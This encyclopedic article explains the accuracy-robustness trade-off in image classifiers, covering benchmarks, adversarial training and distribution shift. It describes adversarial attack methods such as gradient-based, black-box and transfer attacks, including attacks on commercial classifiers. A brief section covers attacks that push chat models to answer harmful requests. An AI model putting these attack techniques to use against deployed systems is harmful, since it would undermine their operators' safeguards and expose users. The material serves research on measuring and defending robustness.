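# The accuracy-robustness trade-off in machine learning: neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting

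## What accuracy, robustness and trade-off mean

The accuracy-robustness trade-off in machine learning is the idea that making a model more accurate on ordinary data makes it less reliable on noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered data. Most research on it concerns image recognition. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines WideResNet-28-10, a standard neural network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. The network classifies 94.78% of new photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker can change each photograph by an amount that people generally cannot see.

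Other disturbances reduce this network's accuracy less. It still classifies nearly three quarters of the photographs correctly, averaged over a standard set of image corruptions that includes fog, blur, noise and changes of contrast. Whether accuracy comes at the expense of robustness therefore depends on the kind of disturbance and on exactly what is compared.

### Classifiers and clean accuracy

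A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Each input is a list of numbers called features. The features of a loan application might be income, age and debt, and those of a photograph are the colour values of its pixels. The photographs in the example come from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 features. Developers fit a classifier to labelled examples (the training set) and hold back other labelled examples (the test set) to check it. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

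Training needs a finer measure than whether a prediction is right or wrong, so it uses a loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training lowers the average loss, and most attacks work by raising it.

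A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to single features (income above 30,000 or not, debt above 5,000 or not) and returns the answer stored at the end of the branch. A random forest grows many trees, each on a randomly varied version of the training data, and averages their predictions or takes a vote. Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors. Random forests and gradient boosting both produce ensembles, which are models that combine the predictions of several models by averaging, voting or adding.

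When a feature changes slightly, a network's output usually changes slightly too. A tree's output stays the same until the feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. This difference affects how one can attack each kind of model and how easily one can misjudge the result.

### Robust accuracy and the perturbation limit

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the worst alteration within a stated limit:

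$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is one of $n$ test inputs, $y_i$ is its correct class, and $\delta$ is the alteration. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the maximum size of the alteration. At $\varepsilon=0$ the formula gives clean accuracy, and increasing the limit can lower the score but never raise it. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the model misclassifies it.

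The size of a change $\delta$ is commonly measured in two ways. One is the largest change to any one feature, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|$. Limiting it lets an attacker alter every feature at once, as long as no single change exceeds the limit. The other is the Euclidean length, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2}$, which is used to limit the total change across all features.

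The 0% in the opening example uses the largest-change distance with a limit of 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each of the 3,072 values up or down by as much as 8 steps, about 3% of the range. For Euclidean length, the usual limit on the same photographs is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A change of that length spread evenly over the image moves each value by only about 2.3 steps, whereas moving every value by 8 steps gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. But the Euclidean limit also lets an attacker move a single colour value by half its range, which the 8/255 limit does not. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the distance and limit are stated with it.

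Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted these limits in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Researchers had chosen limits small enough that no permitted alteration should change the correct class. Croce and colleagues consider robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker need not stay within either limit.

Nobody can try every $\delta$, and computing the formula exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run attacks and count the inputs on which the attacks fail. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those inputs. Certified methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

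### How attacks work, and how they mislead

A gradient-based attack calculates how the loss responds to a small change in each feature (the gradient) and moves the features in the directions that raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), does this in one full-size step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and moves the input back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. Both are white-box attacks because they need access to the model's internals.

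A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. The attacker can submit many altered inputs and keep the changes that make the correct answer less likely, or can rely on transfer, where inputs altered to fool one model also fool another.

Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. An attacker can train a substitute model, alter inputs to fool it, and then use the altered inputs on the real target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used this method against commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered handwritten digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%. In the same paper, a single decision tree was also vulnerable, misclassifying 87.42% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

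Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs for which the previous attacks failed. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, one searches for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer, and one is a black-box random search. They tested more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for nearly all of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, which seems the right way to read any AutoAttack score.

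Much of that overestimation came from poor attack settings and from gradient masking. Gradient masking makes a network look robust because an attack gets no useful gradient, even though damaging alterations exist. It can happen by accident. If a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on one published network by dividing its raw scores by a constant, which restored the gradients and lowered the measured robustness without changing any of the network's decisions. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same rounding problem in networks trained on voting data.

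Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. They also list warning signs of masked gradients. One is that black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker has strictly more information. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is at fault.

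The original paper for one network on the leaderboard reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40% just by restarting the black-box search 30 times. The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, because standard attacks cannot reliably measure their robustness. A decision tree is one such classifier, so a forest's ability to withstand a gradient-based attack is not evidence that it is robust.

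### Four kinds of robustness

The discussion so far covers worst-case changes to inputs, but inputs can also be corrupted at random, for example by blur, fog or a grainy sensor. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness to both in terms of the set of all inputs that a model gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted input falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input has no member of the set within distance $\varepsilon$.

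With thousands of features, these two quantities can differ greatly. Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, for images of CIFAR-10's size, that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image. A typical noisy copy is at a Euclidean distance of 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. An attacker can deliberately change the image in the direction of that error, which random noise almost never does.

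Experiments support this. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that first described adversarial examples, reports that one small network still classified every handwritten digit correctly after random noise of size 0.1 was added. Deliberately chosen alterations averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every digit. The WideResNet from the opening example scores 73.46% on RobustBench's test of common corruptions but 0% under attack. Training with random noise also does little to protect a network against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, and the networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of attacked digits, about as many as a network trained without noise.

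Making a network more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training, which uses worst-case altered copies of the training inputs, made a network more robust to noise but reduced its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. This is probably because the training made the network less sensitive to fine-grained patterns and more sensitive to broad, smooth ones, and changing the contrast mostly affects the broad ones.

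Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It occurs without tampering, for example when photographs come from another source or customers from another year. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on several sets of images that differed from it naturally. Robustness to artificial alterations rarely carried over to the natural shifts.

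The word "robust" is ambiguous. Suppose one model drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The first loses less accuracy, but the second is still more accurate on the new data. Taori and colleagues ask whether a model does better under the shift than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy would. Adversarially trained networks did so on difficult video frames, by 6.7 points on average. Yet those built on ResNet-50, a common network design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version. Someone choosing a model to deploy would care more about this difference in accuracy than about the 6.7-point gain.

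Robustness to errors in the training data is a separate property, because these errors do their harm while the model is being fitted. An outlier is a data point far from most of the others, and it may be an error or a rare but true case. Label noise means that some training examples have wrong labels. A model is robust in this sense if outliers and label noise in its training data have little effect on its accuracy on correctly labelled test data. Stability under small changes to the input does not provide this robustness, since a classifier can consistently give a wrong answer that it learned from a wrong label.

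### Three claims under one name

"The trade-off" can mean that, across a population of models, the more accurate ones are more fragile. Researchers can test this by checking whether robustness falls as clean accuracy rises. The answer can depend on the kind of robustness. Under natural distribution shift, Taori and colleagues found that ordinary networks with higher clean accuracy were also more accurate on the new data, with very few exceptions.

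They may instead mean that making a given model robust lowers its accuracy. Testing this means comparing two versions of the same model, one trained normally and one trained for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made roughly this comparison for 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 limit and found them on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

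RobustBench's leaderboard illustrates the difference between these two claims. An adversarially trained network from 2018 has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The top entry, from 2024, is better on both measures, at 93.68% and 73.71%, with a larger network and 300 million additional synthetic training images. But its clean accuracy is lower than that of the much smaller, normally trained network from the opening example, so robustness may well have reduced its clean accuracy.

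The claim that no model can be both accurate and robust is much stronger. It covers every possible classifier for a task, so experiments alone can't establish it. It needs a proof, which must rest on assumptions about the data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives one for an artificial dataset, in which near-perfect accuracy requires a classifier to rely on many weak clues that an attacker can reverse. If real photographs are not like that, the losses that Bunzel measured would reflect the limits of current training methods and data, and better ones could remove them.

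## Are more accurate networks more fragile?

Among ordinary image classifiers, those with higher accuracy on clean images also tend to do better on corrupted or unfamiliar photographs. The best-known evidence for the opposite pattern comes from deliberate attacks. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to alter a photograph to fool each of 18 ImageNet networks. They concluded that more accurate networks were generally easier to fool.

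### How small an alteration is enough

The networks ranged from AlexNet, whose success in 2012 made deep networks the dominant approach to image recognition, to NASNet from 2017. Their clean accuracy ran from 41.5% to 82.7% on a task with 1,000 classes. Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set and, for each network, dropped those it misclassified. They then attacked the rest, usually aiming for a particular wrong class, and searched for the smallest alteration that worked. The strongest attacks succeeded almost every time on every network, but the size of the alteration needed differed between networks.

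For the largest-change distance, with colour values running from 0 to 1, they fitted this formula:

$$\text{smallest alteration}\approx 0.062+0.029\,\ln(\text{classification error})$$

AlexNet's classification error (1 minus clean accuracy) is 43.1%, for which the formula gives 0.038, or about 10 of the 255 steps in a colour value. NASNet's error is 17.3%, which gives 0.011, or about 3 steps. Each halving of the error lowers the result by 0.02. The relation was similar for Euclidean length and for a score that estimates the smallest damaging alteration without running an attack.

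This is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it looks. Su and colleagues fitted the formula to only six of the 18 networks, those on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network in the study was both more accurate and harder to fool. Choosing networks this way guarantees a downward slope, because a more accurate network on the frontier is always easier to fool. The fit therefore describes how steeply robustness fell as accuracy rose among the best networks available in 2018. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, since the formula reaches zero at a clean accuracy of about 88%.

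Accuracy and robustness are only loosely related, since networks off the frontier can be much easier to fool than similarly accurate networks on it. One version of MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, had a clean accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's 56.9%, but it was among the easiest to fool, while AlexNet was the hardest. Su and colleagues found that architecture (the way a network's layers are arranged and connected) mattered more than size. AlexNet and Inception-ResNet-v2 have 60 million and 56 million adjustable weights, but according to the formula, the smallest alteration that fools Inception-ResNet-v2 is less than half the size of AlexNet's.

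Within three families of networks, deeper networks were slightly more robust under the largest-change distance. In one of these families, the ResNets, clean accuracy also rose from 75.6% with 50 layers to 77.8% with 152. Accuracy and robustness therefore improved together, the reverse of the pattern on the frontier.

Each network was tested on a slightly different set of photographs, because the ones it misclassified were removed. To check whether this explained the pattern, Su and colleagues repeated the test on the 327 photographs that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the pattern remained. They suggest that accurate networks may be more sensitive to fine differences, such as those between breeds of dog, and that this sensitivity also lets smaller alterations change the answer. That seems plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

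### Fog, blur and noise

For random corruptions, the answer depends on how one measures robustness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur, sensor noise and heavy JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. The tested networks must not have trained on these corruptions.

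Hendrycks and Dietterich use two scores, both of which set AlexNet at 100 and treat lower as better. If $E_s$ is a network's error rate at severity $s$ of some corruption, and $A_s$ is AlexNet's, the scores for that corruption are

$$\text{corruption error}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_s E_s}{\sum_s A_s},\qquad \text{relative corruption error}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_s (E_s-E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_s (A_s-A_{\text{clean}})}$$

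The first score measures how often the network is wrong on corrupted images. The second measures how much worse it gets when the corruption is added. Averaging over all 15 corruptions gives the figures in this table from Hendrycks and Dietterich:

| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Mean relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
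| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

One kind of random noise, for example, lowers AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to 11.4%, a loss of about 45 points, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 29%, a loss of about 47 points. ResNet-50 still classifies more than twice as many noisy images correctly, but its accuracy falls slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better overall accuracy.

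Later designs did better on both scores. ResNeXt-101 was the most accurate network in the table and also lost the least accuracy on corrupted images. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but did better on corrupted ones by either measure, so clean accuracy alone does not determine robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested two compact networks, on the theory that simpler models might be more robust, but both did worse on corrupted images than larger networks.

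The relative score also has a weakness, because comparing losses of accuracy tends to favour poor classifiers, which have less to lose. AlexNet has only 56.5 points of accuracy to lose, and a classifier that guessed at random would lose none.

### Effective robustness

The comparison that Taori and colleagues use, with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy, avoids this problem. To make it, they plot ordinary models by clean accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data, then fit a line after rescaling both axes. If $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that this line predicts, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

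$$\rho(f)=\text{shifted accuracy}(f)-\beta\big(\text{clean accuracy}(f)\big)$$

The two models discussed earlier dropped from 80% to 75% and from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy score 72% on the shifted data, and those with 90% score 82%, then the first model is 3 points above expectation and the second is 6 points below it. A model has zero effective robustness when it does about as well under the shift as its clean accuracy predicts. The second model would have had zero effective robustness if it had scored 82%, even though it would have lost 8 points and the first model lost only 5.

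Very few of the models Taori and colleagues tested were far above the line. On ImageNetV2, a test set collected by closely repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the best of the high-accuracy models trained on much more data lost 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 expected from the line. Extra data did not always help, and one network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line. People do about equally well on both test sets, so harder photographs probably don't fully explain the remaining loss.

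### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this pattern holds. They trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models, both neural networks and older methods such as random forests. The tasks included recognising objects, classifying land use from satellite images and identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

On many of these shifts, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line. It was 0.996 for the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, 0.984 for satellite images from later years and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog. Changing a model's size, training length or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely away from it. On these shifts, the model with higher clean accuracy was nearly always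 more accurate on the new data too.

Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of how such a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and it also displaces the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained before the shift, with high probability,

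$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so moving from 98% to 99% counts for more than moving from 50% to 51%. With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, clean accuracies of 80% and 90% become 72% and 82%, as in the worked example above. The approximation improves as $d$ grows, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to the one direction the classifier uses.

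The proof assumes a random direction, so it does not cover an attacker, who can pick the most damaging one. Miller and colleagues note that robustness to attacks does not follow the line in practice either. Ordinary networks have little or none, whatever their clean accuracy, while several special training methods provide a substantial amount. Su and colleagues' result is compatible with accuracy on the line because the two concern different disturbances. How a network was trained also matters far more for its robust accuracy than the differences among ordinary networks that Su and colleagues measured.

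The linear trend also breaks down under some random disturbances. For one kind of noise added to CIFAR-10 photographs, $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs. This fits their mathematical model, in which the trend holds if the shift rescales the variation in the data but can fail if the shift changes the pattern of that variation.

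### When the relation reverses

A model can become more accurate by relying on a shortcut, a clue that happens to go with the correct answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. If the clue points to the wrong answer in use, the models that relied on it most will lose the most accuracy. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives a small example with text classifiers, where the shortcut was a clue involving actors. On clean text, ordinary training scored 75.9% and a method designed to ignore unstable clues scored 71.6%. When the clue pointed to the wrong answer, ordinary training fell to 57.4% and the other method to 67.1%. When it pointed to the right answer, ordinary training was ahead by more than 14 points, so an average over all the test conditions would hide much of the difference.

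Something similar can happen without a planted cue. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models must detect tumour tissue in images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Miller and colleagues had already found no clear linear relationship between accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one.

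Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17 using ten copies of one network design, each trained from a different random start. They retrained the final layer of each copy for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new hospital moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The differences in clean accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when they trained sets of 24 final layers, pushing each one to rely on different features. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

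Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern. It disappeared from Teney and colleagues' own data when they pooled all ten copies and kept only the models trained for ten passes. Many studies also keep only the models with the highest clean accuracy, which excludes any that are more robust but less accurate. However, the best published methods for Camelyon17 use extra knowledge about the task and beat all of Teney and colleagues' models on both measures. The inverse relation there seems to come from what models learn from the data in ordinary training, and better methods can avoid it.

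Wrong training labels can also reverse the positive relation between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images after adding a false link between region and label and corrupting labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher clean accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. The relation was positive when the labels were correct, and positive but weaker when the networks did not memorise all the wrong labels.

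Sanyal and colleagues argue that a network can only memorise a wrong label by using features that are irrelevant to the task. These features do little harm on familiar data, but a shift can change them all at once. In their simulations with linear classifiers, larger training sets with some wrong labels improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data, because the number of wrong labels to memorise grew too. The researchers deliberately created these fairly extreme conditions. Without them, Miller and colleagues had found that the two accuracies rose together along an almost perfect line on satellite images from the same collection.

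Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that accuracy on the line appears because popular test sets leave out the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. If they are right, a near-perfect line is partly a sign that the test set does not measure what researchers built it to measure.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, also found problems in existing test sets. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for new examples that the models with the highest clean accuracy got wrong, separating these from examples that are simply hard to classify. Finding some exceptions proves little, because a search designed to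 find them will tend to succeed. But these examples formed meaningful groups, which is more worrying because a hospital could see good average results while its most accurate model failed on one kind of patient.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are in practice. The positive relation is a reasonable first guess for mild natural shifts, but a direct test is needed when a shortcut is expected to fail.

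### Larger language models

Studies of language models usually compare models by size rather than by clean accuracy, though larger models tend to be more capable. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested several model families on classification tasks, such as spotting spam, under several kinds of attack. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust.

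*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar result for chat models. It compares three versions of Qwen 2.5, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion adjustable weights, on a standard set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. It measures how much computation an attacker needs, because success rates alone can hide large differences in effort. The benefit of size varied with the type of attack. All three models are small by 2026 standards, so the result may not apply to the most capable systems.

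Size does seem to help models learn from adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, although they needed more computation in total. Attackers still had the advantage at every size tested, because doubling the computation spent on defence less than doubled the computation needed for a successful attack. That advantage shrank as models grew, and the paper suggests that adversarial training might eventually favour defenders if models become large enough.

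## What training for robustness costs in accuracy

Making a network robust to deliberate attacks usually lowers its clean accuracy. The loss can be as small as two percentage points if the network only has to withstand very small alterations, but it can be close to 20 points on a task with 100 classes. More training data and larger networks have reduced this loss on photographs but rarely removed it.

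### Attacking the network during training

Most robust networks come from adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Most later work builds on the version by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

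$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The attacker looks for the alteration within the limit that raises the loss most (the inner maximisation), and the developer chooses weights that keep this worst loss low (the outer minimisation). The formula describes ordinary training when $\varepsilon=0$.

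Developers approximate the inner maximisation with projected gradient descent. For each training image, the attack starts from a random alteration within the limit and repeats this update:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient $\nabla_\delta L$, so every colour value moves by the same amount $\alpha$, and clipping keeps each value's change within the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8 and seven steps of size 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. A colour value of 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and seven steps are enough to reach either end from almost any starting point in that range.

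After the last step, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. The developer then runs the attack from scratch on the next batch, because alterations that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

This only works if the attack finds an alteration close to the worst case. If it finds the exact worst case and the loss is smooth, Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that the weight update goes in the right direction. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network. But when Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, the final losses were all similar, so no starting point led to a far more damaging alteration.

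Training against a weaker attack can be useless. At the full limit, networks trained against a one-step attack learned to resist only that attack, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Network size also mattered. Very small networks for handwritten digits could become robust only by giving the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

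### The early results

The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, while its robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 45.8%. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, note that both CIFAR-10 networks classified every clean training image correctly. The adversarially trained network also classified every attacked training image correctly. It was therefore large enough to be accurate and robust on images it had seen, and it lost accuracy only on new ones.

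This suggests that the network had too little data. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on different fractions of CIFAR-10, the difference in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. They illustrate why with a problem in which the correct function looks like a staircase. Most examples lie at the middle of a step, so a straight line fits them well, and a few examples are enough to find it. A robust model has to be flat around each example, so it must learn the steps, which takes more data. On digits, where a robust solution is probably simpler, they found that adversarial training slightly improved clean accuracy. They predicted from the CIFAR-10 trend that enough data would eliminate the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 too.

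### Choosing the balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of an attacked classifier into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for an attacker to push them across. The adversarially trained network above has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%. The ordinary network has a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 91.7%.

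Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second penalises the network when its prediction for an altered image differs from its prediction for the original, whether or not either is correct. This second term doesn't require labels, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images. The coefficient $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the balance between the two terms.

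A ResNet-18, a fairly small network, had 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with the coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.1. At 1, the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 1 to 5 gained only about one.

A better training method can still improve both clean and robust accuracy, so part of the accuracy lost in early work came from the method used. With a larger network and $\beta=1$, TRADES reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under a similar attack. Raising $\beta$ to 6 increased robust accuracy to 56.61% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.92%.

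Zhang and colleagues also give an artificial example in which no method could avoid the trade-off. Inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into intervals of length $\varepsilon$, and the correct class switches from each interval to the next. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The trade-off arises because an alteration within the limit can change the correct class, which researchers generally assume does not happen with photographs.

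Developers can also set the balance through the perturbation limit they use in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of several limits and tested them all against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10:

| Limit used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
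|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 76.80% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 78.61% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 43.10% |

Training a network to resist small alterations lowers its clean accuracy only slightly. Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy at 2/255 by almost 68 points. Training for stronger attacks than the network will face reduces accuracy unnecessarily. The network trained at 8/255 is less accurate than the one trained at 2/255, both on clean images and under attacks at 2/255.

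### The cost across 186 robust networks

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but leave out what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel therefore compared the clean accuracy of 186 networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The comparison covers four settings, including CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10's but with 100 classes. This table gives the average difference in percentage points:

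| Setting | Robust networks | Best ordinary network | Best up to the same year | Median ordinary network | Same or similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.92 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.70 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, largest change 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −29.40 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
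| ImageNet, largest change 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −17.76 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Bunzel also used the median of the ten best ordinary networks and got results close to those for the single best. Leaving out ordinary networks trained on extra data changes the averages by at most about one point.

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one is useful to someone who could deploy either, but the gap in accuracy also reflects differences in design. The design-matched columns give a closer estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training itself. By that estimate, the loss is smallest under the Euclidean limit and largest on CIFAR-100.

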